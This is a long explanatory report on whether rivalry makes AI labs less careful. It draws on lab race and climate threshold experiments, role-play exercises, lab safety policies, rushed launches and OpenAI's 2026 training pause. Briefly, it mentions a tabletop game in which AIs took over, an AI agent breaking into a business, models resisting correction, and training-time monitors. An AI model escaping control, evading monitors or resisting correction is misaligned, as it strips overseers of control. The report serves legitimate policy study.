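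Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six coin-flip gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction came true. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices that 338 people made from the second round on. Players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk, and those who had picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose it.

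After seeing these results, the researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent. This group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, a modest but statistically significant difference. But the three groups played on different dates and differed in other ways. South Africans, for instance, made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and only 23 percent of the 60 percent group. When the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference was no longer significant.

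The rules help explain why the size of the risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chose Safe, a player who did the same would tie and earn 59 units. A single Unsafe choice would win the whole prize and add only a small risk, even in the most dangerous version. It would raise the player's expected earnings to 109 units if the maximum risk was 10 percent, 103 if it was 60 percent and 99 if it was 90 percent.

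The findings about rivals and falling behind are exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for them after their predictions had failed. The table shows the main estimates. A positive number means Unsafe was more likely, and p is the probability of an estimate at least that far from zero if there were no real effect. Researchers usually want p below 0.05.

| | Full regression | Same, without first-round choices | Preregistered type of model |
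|---|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) |
| Each step ahead of the rival | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |
| Player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 (p below 0.1) | – | – |

The rival's last move had the clearest effect. If a player in a close race had just chosen Safe, and had a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe next when the rival had also chosen Safe, the first estimate puts that chance at about 65 percent when the rival had chosen Unsafe.

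The evidence about falling behind is weaker, although the paper takes its title from it. The estimate in the table applies only when both players had just chosen Safe. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the sign reverses, and those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler regression that ignores these combinations shows no sign that players who were behind took more risks. Also, under the rules only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe without danger and earn 1.4 units more per round.

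Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations, since each choice depended on what had happened earlier in the race. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the AI race, funded Han's work on the study.

The researchers also built a model in which players copy successful strategies. At a maximum risk of 10 percent, always choosing Unsafe does best. At 60 percent, the best strategy is to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move, and at 90 percent it is to start with Safe and then copy. But the model fits the volunteers' behavior only if its players pay little attention to which strategies succeed.

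Most importantly, a player's Unsafe choices in this experiment cut the rival's earnings and could keep the rival from winning the prize, but they raised only the player's own risk of a setback. The results therefore cannot show whether people would slow down to avoid a disaster that kills both the winner and the loser.

### A disaster that strikes everyone

Researchers who study climate negotiations have run games in which all members of a group lose together. In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave €40 to each player in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, every player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had not contributed, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about the climate. If it fell short, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the version of the game.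 According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, most groups missed the target, and only about half reached it even when the risk of loss was 90 percent.

If every player gave an equal share of the target, each contributed €20 and kept €20. If nobody contributed, each kept an average of €36 when the probability of loss was 10 percent, €20 when it was 50 percent and €4 when it was 90 percent. Selfish players therefore had no reason to prefer reaching the target when the probability was 10 or 50 percent. At 90 percent, players who met the target with equal shares kept five times as much as they would have kept on average if nobody had contributed, yet many groups still missed it.

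Groups did much better when they could discuss a plan and knew exactly what they had to achieve. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips and another €20 in reserve. A student's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to every member of the group, but each member lost €15 if the group bought fewer chips than a threshold. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, though neither was binding.

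In some groups, the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In others, they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, and a computerized wheel picked the number after they had bought their chips. Barrett and Dannenberg also ran versions in which the loss could be anything from €10 to €20.

| Threshold | Loss per student | Groups that avoided disaster | Average chips per group | Students who kept their pledge |
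|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 | 98% |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 | 18% |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 | 25% |

Uncertainty about the severity of the disaster made no significant difference, but uncertainty about the threshold that triggered it ruined cooperation. When the students knew the threshold, each could see that their own share mattered. If the other nine bought 15 chips each, the tenth could save €5 by buying only ten, but would then lose €15 in the disaster. When the threshold was uncertain, an extra €1 chip reduced the chance of disaster by at most one percentage point. That was worth 15 cents to the buyer, plus the 5 cents that every chip paid. The chip was worth €2 to the whole group, so each student wanted the others to buy chips.

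The students did not give up on safety altogether. When the threshold was uncertain, more than a third bought exactly ten chips, the number available at the low price. AI labs may similarly take the easy precautions and skip those that would slow them down.

In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) asked how much uncertainty about the threshold a group can tolerate and still cooperate. They compared five conditions with 100 students each, although two have the same results as in 2012 and probably come from the same groups. According to their theory, cooperation could be an equilibrium only if the range of possible thresholds was narrower than about 16 chips.

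With a range of 145 to 155, four of the ten groups bought enough chips to rule out disaster, and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding it. All ten groups suffered the disaster with a range of 140 to 160, as did all ten with a range of 135 to 165. The share of students who kept their pledges fell from 80 percent in the narrowest of these ranges to 55 percent in the next and 46 percent in the widest. Cooperation collapsed once the range passed the predicted limit, even though the danger had barely changed.

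*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* describes an experiment in which every group succeeded when it knew the threshold. Uncertainty about the threshold generally reduced success, especially when players did not know the probabilities either. The uncertainty is greater still for AI, because nobody knows how capable a system has to be before people lose control of it, and nobody can list the possible thresholds with their probabilities. The results therefore suggest that labs would struggle to pace themselves in the way Fudenberg and Koh describe, in which firms can see the safety threshold and stay below it. Labs might find it easier to agree on a limit if they all accepted a clear sign of danger, but Barrett and Dannenberg warn that such signs can be false, fail to appear or come too late to act on.

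The size of an AI catastrophe could, however, make cooperation easier to sustain. In Barrett and Dannenberg's theory, the tolerable range is the loss divided by 95 cents, which is the price of an expensive chip minus the 5 cents it pays back. A loss of €15 allows a range of about 16 chips, but a loss of €95 would allow a range of 100. If extinction is vastly worse than anything a lab gives up by slowing down, cooperation could be an equilibrium despite great uncertainty. The experiments did not test losses on that scale, and even with such losses, the players would have to trust one another to choose the safer equilibrium.

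The climate games also differ from an AI race in ways that make cooperation easier. Nobody won a prize for getting ahead, and generous players could make up for a selfish one, whereas a single reckless lab might cause a catastrophe however careful the others were. Even so, two of the groups that knew the threshold failed because one student in each bought far fewer chips than promised, though the rest of the group did its part.

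Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that fear of an uncertain threshold is too weak to rely on and that countries need other reasons to cooperate. They point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that stay out. A country that would lose more from these restrictions than it saves by staying out will want to join, as long as others do. A penalty on labs that race while others hold back would work in the same way, without anyone having to know where the danger begins.

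### Role-play with experts and officials

Role-play exercises do without exact rules so that players can do things the designers did not think of, such as negotiating treaties, stealing models or changing sides. In the game *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and companies developing AI. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) described an early version after 30 sessions. The designers developed it with AI strategy researchers and hoped to reach people and organizations working on AI policy.

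Facilitators later looked back on 43 games played over four years. In their experience, races destabilized the simulated world, and players needed international cooperation to limit the risk of catastrophe. Players repeatedly reached agreements but struggled to maintain them. Cybersecurity was also critical. The interests of companies and their governments often conflicted, and an unexpected crisis could suddenly change the direction of AI development.

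These observations are useful as a list of things that can go wrong with a plan, but they are much weaker evidence about how often races lead to disaster. Facilitators are likely to remember dramatic games best, and people who sign up for a game about AI risk may already expect a race. Even an exact count of disasters would partly reflect the assumptions of the designers, who decide how dangerous it is to hurry, and the facilitators, who decide whether an unusual plan works.

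Two games based on a tabletop exercise from the AI Futures Project show how much the starting assumptions matter. In one, the American government was more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China's government was the worried and competent one, the rest of the world behaved as the players thought it would in reality, and the AIs won easily. The AIs' goals also depended partly on luck, because the person playing the AIs drew them from a range that included friendly and hostile goals.

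Since 2025, more of the players have been officials. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants usually act as the US president's senior security advisers during a crisis. Rich Girven of RAND wrote in October 2025 that his team had run 52 two-hour sessions over the previous year, using nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders taking part. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

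Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four sessions about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in a later *Infinite Potential* report, describe ten sessions about a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The 119 participants included senior government officials. In Canada, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, held a full-day exercise in spring 2025 with people from government, universities and business. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* is based on that exercise.

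These players know far more about government than a typical volunteer does, but in the two RAND scenarios they manage a crisis that has already begun. Nobody has to decide, as the head of a lab, whether to delay a model while a rival catches up, so the exercises don't test whether competition makes lab leaders reckless. Girven says their purpose is preparedness, not prediction. They may help officials respond better to an accident and take the danger more seriously.

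### From volunteers to chief executives

The heads of AI labs face far higher stakes than any of these players. Fernández Domingos and Han's volunteers competed for £2, and Barrett and Dannenberg's students could lose €15 they had just received. A lab leader could gain a fortune and a place in history, or die along with everyone else. A larger possible loss should make people more careful, but a larger prize should make them bolder, so it isn't clear which way the small stakes distort the results.

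Founders of AI companies may also be unusually willing to gamble. Attitudes to risk had no detectable effect in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment or in Barrett and Dannenberg's first one, which is mildly reassuring. But a choice among gambles that pay at most £1.40 is weak evidence of whether someone would risk a company, let alone their life.

A more serious difference is that the experimenters told everyone the odds. In the race experiment, each player's screen showed both companies' progress and accumulated risk. Lab leaders have no such display and disagree widely about the danger. A leader who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent faces different incentives from one who puts it at 40 percent, and these experiments do not test whether an argument could bring their estimates closer together. On the other hand, leaders can talk to each other for years and hire lawyers to draft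 an agreement. The volunteers in the race were anonymous and had two minutes for each decision.

Differences between conditions are therefore more likely to carry over to lab leaders than the success rates themselves. Half of Milinski's groups failed at a 90 percent risk, but that does not mean labs have a 50 percent chance of cooperating. Leaders would probably also find it harder to respect a limit if nobody knew where it was.

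Chief executives also answer to boards and investors, who can replace them. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports on 630 German students who played versions of Milinski's game with a 90 percent risk of loss. In one version, the students elected representatives to play for them and could vote them out after each game. The students tended to elect selfish players, who gave less than their fair share and left others to make up the shortfall. If investors choose leaders in the same way, they may soon replace a chief executive who decides to slow down with a bolder one.

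## What the companies' conduct shows

AI labs have competed openly for customers since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Their written safety policies and record of launches and delays offer some evidence of whether rivalry has made them less careful.

### What the safety policies allow when a rival is careless

Most leading labs publish a safety policy that lists dangerous abilities a model might acquire, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the lab intends to have in place by the time it does. The policies are largely voluntary, and each lab can rewrite its own. In their policies, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all explain how a competitor's behavior could affect their precautions.

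OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If another lab releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in the same area. It must first confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other lab.

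Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark was among the critics of this clause. OpenAI says the last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but having stronger safeguards than the most careless lab is easy if that lab has almost none. The condition about overall risk is stricter, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has been met.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company consider competitors when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, though it has no separate clause about them. For misuse risks, Google may consider what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. Google reasons that releasing another model probably adds little risk if similar models with few safeguards are already available. The framework does not list this consideration for models that might escape control or automate AI research, but even for those, Google may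 accept security against theft that only matches what other labs provide.

Google has good reason to treat misuse differently. Someone who wants help with a weapon can use the least protected model, so a second unprotected one adds little danger. With loss of control, each lab's system is a separate source of danger. Suppose a careless lab has a 10 percent chance of losing control of its AI, a careful lab has a 1 percent chance, and the two risks are independent. The chance that at least one loses control is 10.9 percent. If the careful lab relaxes until its risk is 5 percent, the total rises to 14.5 percent. That increase of 3.6 percentage points is nearly as large as the 4-point increase there would be if the careless lab did not exist. OpenAI's clause covers AI that speeds up AI research as well as weapons, and the condition about overall risk matters most for AI that speeds up research.

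Anthropic has changed its policy the most. In the May 2025 version, it promised to pause training if a new model needed stronger security than the company had, and to delete any model it could not adequately protect. A footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer had passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

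In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general promise to pause. In the version of July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what the whole industry should do. Anthropic says that it cannot commit to the industry list on its own. It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving AI that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost or has dramatically sped up AI progress:

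- Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

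These promises resemble the pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which a firm in the lead waits for safety to catch up and firms that are level hold back together. But neither promise applies to a close race against a careless competitor, and one careless lab among several is enough to void the second. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

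Anthropic explained the rewrite by saying that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor, one executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement quoted by Firstpost.

This is the clearest case of a leading lab weakening a safety promise and naming its rivals as a reason. It is weaker evidence about the lab's behavior, because Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The company gave up a promise that it expected to become burdensome, and might have used the old footnote anyway. The change may still have damaged trust. Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on his blog, that many close observers thought Anthropic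 had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by labs worthless. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a commitment to caution slows rivals only if they believe it.

### Hurried launches and dissolved teams

Google presented a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021, before it had a serious competitor, but did not release it to the general public. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, the New York Times reported on an internal presentation in which Google said it would "recalibrate" how much risk it would take in releasing AI. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a version of its search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Bloomberg later reported that some employees had urged Google not to launch Bard. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority.

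This episode is better evidence than most because Google's attitude to risk changed within weeks of a rival's success. But Google also had a commercial reason to hold back earlier, since a chatbot might draw people away from the search pages where Google sells advertising. Bard's tendency to make things up was also far less serious than a catastrophe, so the episode is weak evidence of how much risk Google would accept with a far more dangerous system.

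OpenAI presented its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had squeezed their tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The timing suggests that OpenAI wanted to upstage Google, but a company can set an unrealistic deadline even without competition.

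The following April, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in 2023. According to the Financial Times, testers had six months with GPT-4 but sometimes only days with newer models, and people familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI answered that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. It also writes in its *Preparedness Framework* that it can now improve its models more often and needs tests that keep up. It runs automated tests on every model the framework covers and adds slower expert investigations when its safety advisers ask for them.

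Automation can make a shorter test just as good as a longer one, but some dangers take time to discover. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

Some labs have also released models before publishing the documents that describe their safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of a model's abilities, tests and limits, about three weeks later. Google described the first release as experimental. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a model card in August, after researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly criticized the omission. A safety adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities before release, but outsiders could not check the results while people were already using the model.

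The evidence about safety teams is more ambiguous. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superintelligence. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both team leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it would spread the work across its research groups. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Leike's complaint points to commercial pressure, which rivals can increase, but impatient investors would also put that pressure on a company with no rivals.

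The Future of Life Institute's grades for AI companies rose while competition was getting fiercer, so they do not show a steady decline in caution. Over the year from December 2024, Anthropic's overall grade went from C to C+, OpenAI's from D+ to C+, and Google DeepMind's from D+ to C. On existential safety, no company scored above a D in 2025, and the two best got a D+ in 2026. However, the institute changed its criteria from one edition to the next, and labs can earn a better grade by publishing more about their precautions, which need not slow them down.

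The companies trailing the leaders generally scored worst. That fits the idea that trailing competitors take more risks, but differences between the founders could also explain it. People worried about safety founded Anthropic, so it might take more precautions than Meta or xAI even if all three were equally advanced.

### Releases held back

Labs have also given up time and sales out of caution. Anthropic had trained the first version of its model Claude by mid-2022, months before ChatGPT came out, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up the race. It released Claude in March 2023, when the public could already use similar systems. Anthropic probably gave up an early lead by waiting, and its restraint did not last after a rival released its own model.

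In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to use it before attackers had anything similar. The company gave up sales, though a restricted release also saves scarce computing power and advertises the model's strength. The limits applied to customers, so Anthropic could still use the model in its own research. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but it does not necessarily slow the development of more dangerous systems.

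### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI went further and slowed development itself after the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, which had caught its officials unaware, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). It immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then let individual projects resume as it made them safer.

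On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and would pause internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

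OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, and many other projects were waiting for safer systems. The company gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to those systems.

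OpenAI also expanded its automatic monitoring of models during training and testing. If an alarm suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company acknowledged that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

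This is strong evidence against the claim that no lab can ever slow down alone. OpenAI delayed both training and a release without waiting for its rivals to do the same. David Tan's model predicts that a limited disaster will not slow the racers unless it changes their payoffs. The hack was a limited disaster and did slow OpenAI, but it may also have changed the company's payoffs. A developer whose AI agent breaks into another business has to worry about lawsuits, regulators and customers, as well as what the next agent might do.

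The slowdown had limits. In August, OpenAI let some training of Astra continue under its strictest security rules. The company's *Preparedness Framework* requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, so it may have technically complied. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September, and the company released the model that month with stronger safeguards.

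In 2025, OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. In August 2026 it was still planning a revision, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), and on 1 September it still referred readers to the 2025 version. The model had reached the threshold before the new rules were ready. Competition could explain why OpenAI did not wait for them, but so could confidence in the safeguards it had just built.

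### The "race to the top"

Anthropic has argued that competition can also make labs safer. If one lab adopts a good precaution, customers, employees and officials may expect the same from its rivals. Anthropic's leaders call this a "race to the top".

Published safety policies are the best example. Anthropic issued its first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. In May 2024, Google DeepMind became the third company to adopt one, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. That month, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by the time METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

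Some of the contents also spread. OpenAI notes that its reports on what a model can do and how well the safeguards work parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's policy influenced OpenAI's criteria for which dangers to track. Embedded evaluators may spread in the same way. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the first four groups to start such work at OpenAI in November 2026.

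Anthropic has even made copying competitors' precautions part of its policy. If a competitor adopts a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could match at the same cost or less, the company promises to make a significant effort to match it, but it does not promise to delay a model to do so. A precaution that takes months of work is harder to spread this way, because a rival can gain an advantage by refusing to copy it.

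The companies at Seoul did agree to one potentially expensive precaution, which was not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Less than two years later, Anthropic, which had published the first policy of this kind, withdrew its own general promise to pause because it did not want to be bound alone. The race to the top had led rivals to make the promise in writing, but Anthropic was not confident enough that they would keep it.

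Competition also only partly explains why some safety practices did spread. The British and South Korean governments hosted the Seoul summit, and a California law now requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks. Labs may have copied one another partly because governments were asking them all for the same thing.

### Other reasons for haste

Nobody can observe how a lab would have behaved without rivals. Investors want a return on the enormous sums they have put into chips and data centers, and they would want one from a monopolist too. Many leaders also believe strongly in AI's benefits, and one who accepted Bostrom's argument for haste might hurry even without competitors.

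Suppose, for example, that a lab with close rivals shortens its safety tests in eight launches out of ten, and that without rivals it would still have done so in five because of impatient investors. Outsiders might blame competition for all eight hurried launches, although it caused only three. If the lab would have hurried only one launch without rivals, competition would have caused seven, but the public record would look the same.

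Employees' accounts of motives help somewhat, but employees know more about their own team's deadlines than about why executives set them. Executives have reasons to choose the most flattering explanation. A company that wants to drop an expensive promise sounds better blaming competitors than blaming investors. The public also learns of most hurried tests through leaks, while a launch a lab quietly delays may never make the news. OpenAI appears in many of these episodes, which may mean it is more careless than its rivals or that its staff talk to journalists more.

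Researchers could learn more if labs published how long they tested each model and how much computing power they gave to safety work. If labs tested for less time whenever a rival was about to launch and for longer whenever they had a comfortable lead, competition would be the most likely cause, because steady pressure from investors would not produce that pattern.

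## What leaders, staff and experts say they believe

Most heads of the leading American labs already think AI could kill everyone. They have said publicly for years that the danger is real, and several also said so in private emails that later came out in a lawsuit. Evidence of danger might therefore do less to persuade them than it would to persuade leaders who think AI is safe.

### What the leaders say in public

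In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lila Ibrahim, now Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed it too, according to Fortune (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, did not sign it.

Altman had used stronger words in 2015, when he called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Amodei said in 2025 there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", and that Musk has put the risk of extinction as high as 20 percent. Amodei's figure may include disasters that leave many people alive. Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025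 that the risk was above zero and probably not negligible, but that an exact figure would suggest more precision than anyone has.

Amodei is building AI despite the dangers because he thinks that powerful AI is coming anyway, that it is worth having and that his own company builds it more carefully. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) writes that humanity is entering a "turbulent and inevitable" rite of passage, and he believes that people can come through it and gain enormously in health and prosperity. He sees a decent chance that much stronger government action will become necessary, but wants firmer evidence of imminent danger first. In early 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*) that he had left OpenAI because its leaders did not seem to take the dangers seriously.

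Hassabis mainly stresses the benefits of AGI. In TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, he gave them as his reason for spending his whole career on it.

Zuckerberg disagrees with the other four about what to fear. On 10 August 2026, he wrote in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that he finds it surprising that AI developers talk so much of doom. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others raise. He accepts that AI could, at worst, endanger humanity. His remedy is to give everyone a superintelligent assistant, so that the assistants and their owners keep one another in check. He argues that people will not trust an assistant that works against them, so if billions come to use one, somebody will have solved alignment.

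That inference is doubtful, because customers can judge how an assistant handles their email but not how it would behave if it became able to resist correction. Platformer objects that Zuckerberg never explains how his plan would cope with a disaster that people cannot learn from afterwards, such as an engineered pandemic. His essay also clearly describes the pressure to race. Once AI can improve itself, he writes, any lab that does not let its system direct substantial computing power to self-improvement will fall behind.

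### The emails in Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for abandoning the company's charitable purpose. After a three-week trial in spring 2026, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The judge had told both sides to keep the dangers of AI out of the trial. She also told Musk's lawyers that he, "despite these risks", was building a company in the same field, according to Fortune (2026). The verdict is therefore weak evidence of anyone's beliefs, but the case made public messages that OpenAI's founders exchanged before they had a product to sell.

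On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", according to *OpenAI Email Archives*, a transcript on the forum LessWrong. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. He offered no evidence that AI was unstoppable, and DeepMind had hardly any serious competitors at the time.

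Musk was willing to give the new lab time he would otherwise have spent on SpaceX and Tesla. If he really believed that AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, he wrote that November, "then action should follow belief". *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Field, 2026) describes the email, which was a trial exhibit. He acted by funding a second lab. By February 2016, DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", because he thought it wanted a single mind to rule the world.

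Musk has traced his distrust of Google to a quarrel with its co-founder Larry Page. According to a New York Times account that a reader quotes in *OpenAI Email Archives*, Page looked forward to many kinds of intelligence competing for resources, with the best one winning. Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist" for favoring humans. If this account is right, Page may not have seen machines replacing humans as a loss. The argument that a race defeats itself would not persuade a leader who holds that view.

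OpenAI's founders also came to fear one another. In September 2017, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, told Musk that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they shared his worry that Hassabis might create one. Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough, and left the board the following February. According to DW (2026), Altman repeated at the trial that Musk was the one who had wanted control.

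In a January 2018 email, Brockman argued against racing, writing, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He added that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. OpenAI (2024) published the email while defending the lawsuit. The statement was not purely private, since Brockman included it in a list of ways to keep the "moral high ground", which he called the company's biggest tool. He also wrote that OpenAI alone was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years.

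OpenAI's leaders have also discussed money and rivalry. Sutskever and Brockman admitted in 2017 that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had kept them from challenging Musk over control. In an email to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, Altman wrote that releasing a small language model would discourage others from releasing similar ones and make it harder for new projects to raise money. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the email in a blog post (Willison 2026). Fewer competitors might make a race safer, but Altman did not mention safety in that passage.

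Each side in a lawsuit chooses the documents that help it, so the emails are not a fair sample of what the founders thought. They are still better evidence than speeches, because the founders were mostly trying to persuade each other. In the emails, they feared both AGI and whoever might own it, and the second fear gave them a reason to build it themselves. Evidence that AGI is dangerous does not reduce the fear that a rival will use it to become a dictator, but a rule that stops every lab would.

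### What the staff say

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon wrote that many executives speak moderately to the press but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed publicly. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. According to Gaydio, he also said that the risk from present models is low and that he worries about AI that builds smarter versions of itself.

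Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. In a Guardian article that Currier quotes on a blog, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, was very optimistic about aligning AI up to the human level but worried about what happens beyond it. Jack Clark, who co-founded the company, called himself both an optimist and "deeply afraid". Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the day after Coxon resigned, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and thinks most people could then die, according to Axios.

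These are the views of people who chose to speak, many of whom work on safety because the danger worries them. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to develop a framework for slowing AI development, Platformer reported. Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, was one of them, despite Zuckerberg's opposition to slowing releases. The concern therefore extends well beyond a few safety researchers. But we can't tell from the signatures what share of all employees agree, because the people who didn't sign include both those who disagreed and those who feared for their jobs.

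### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

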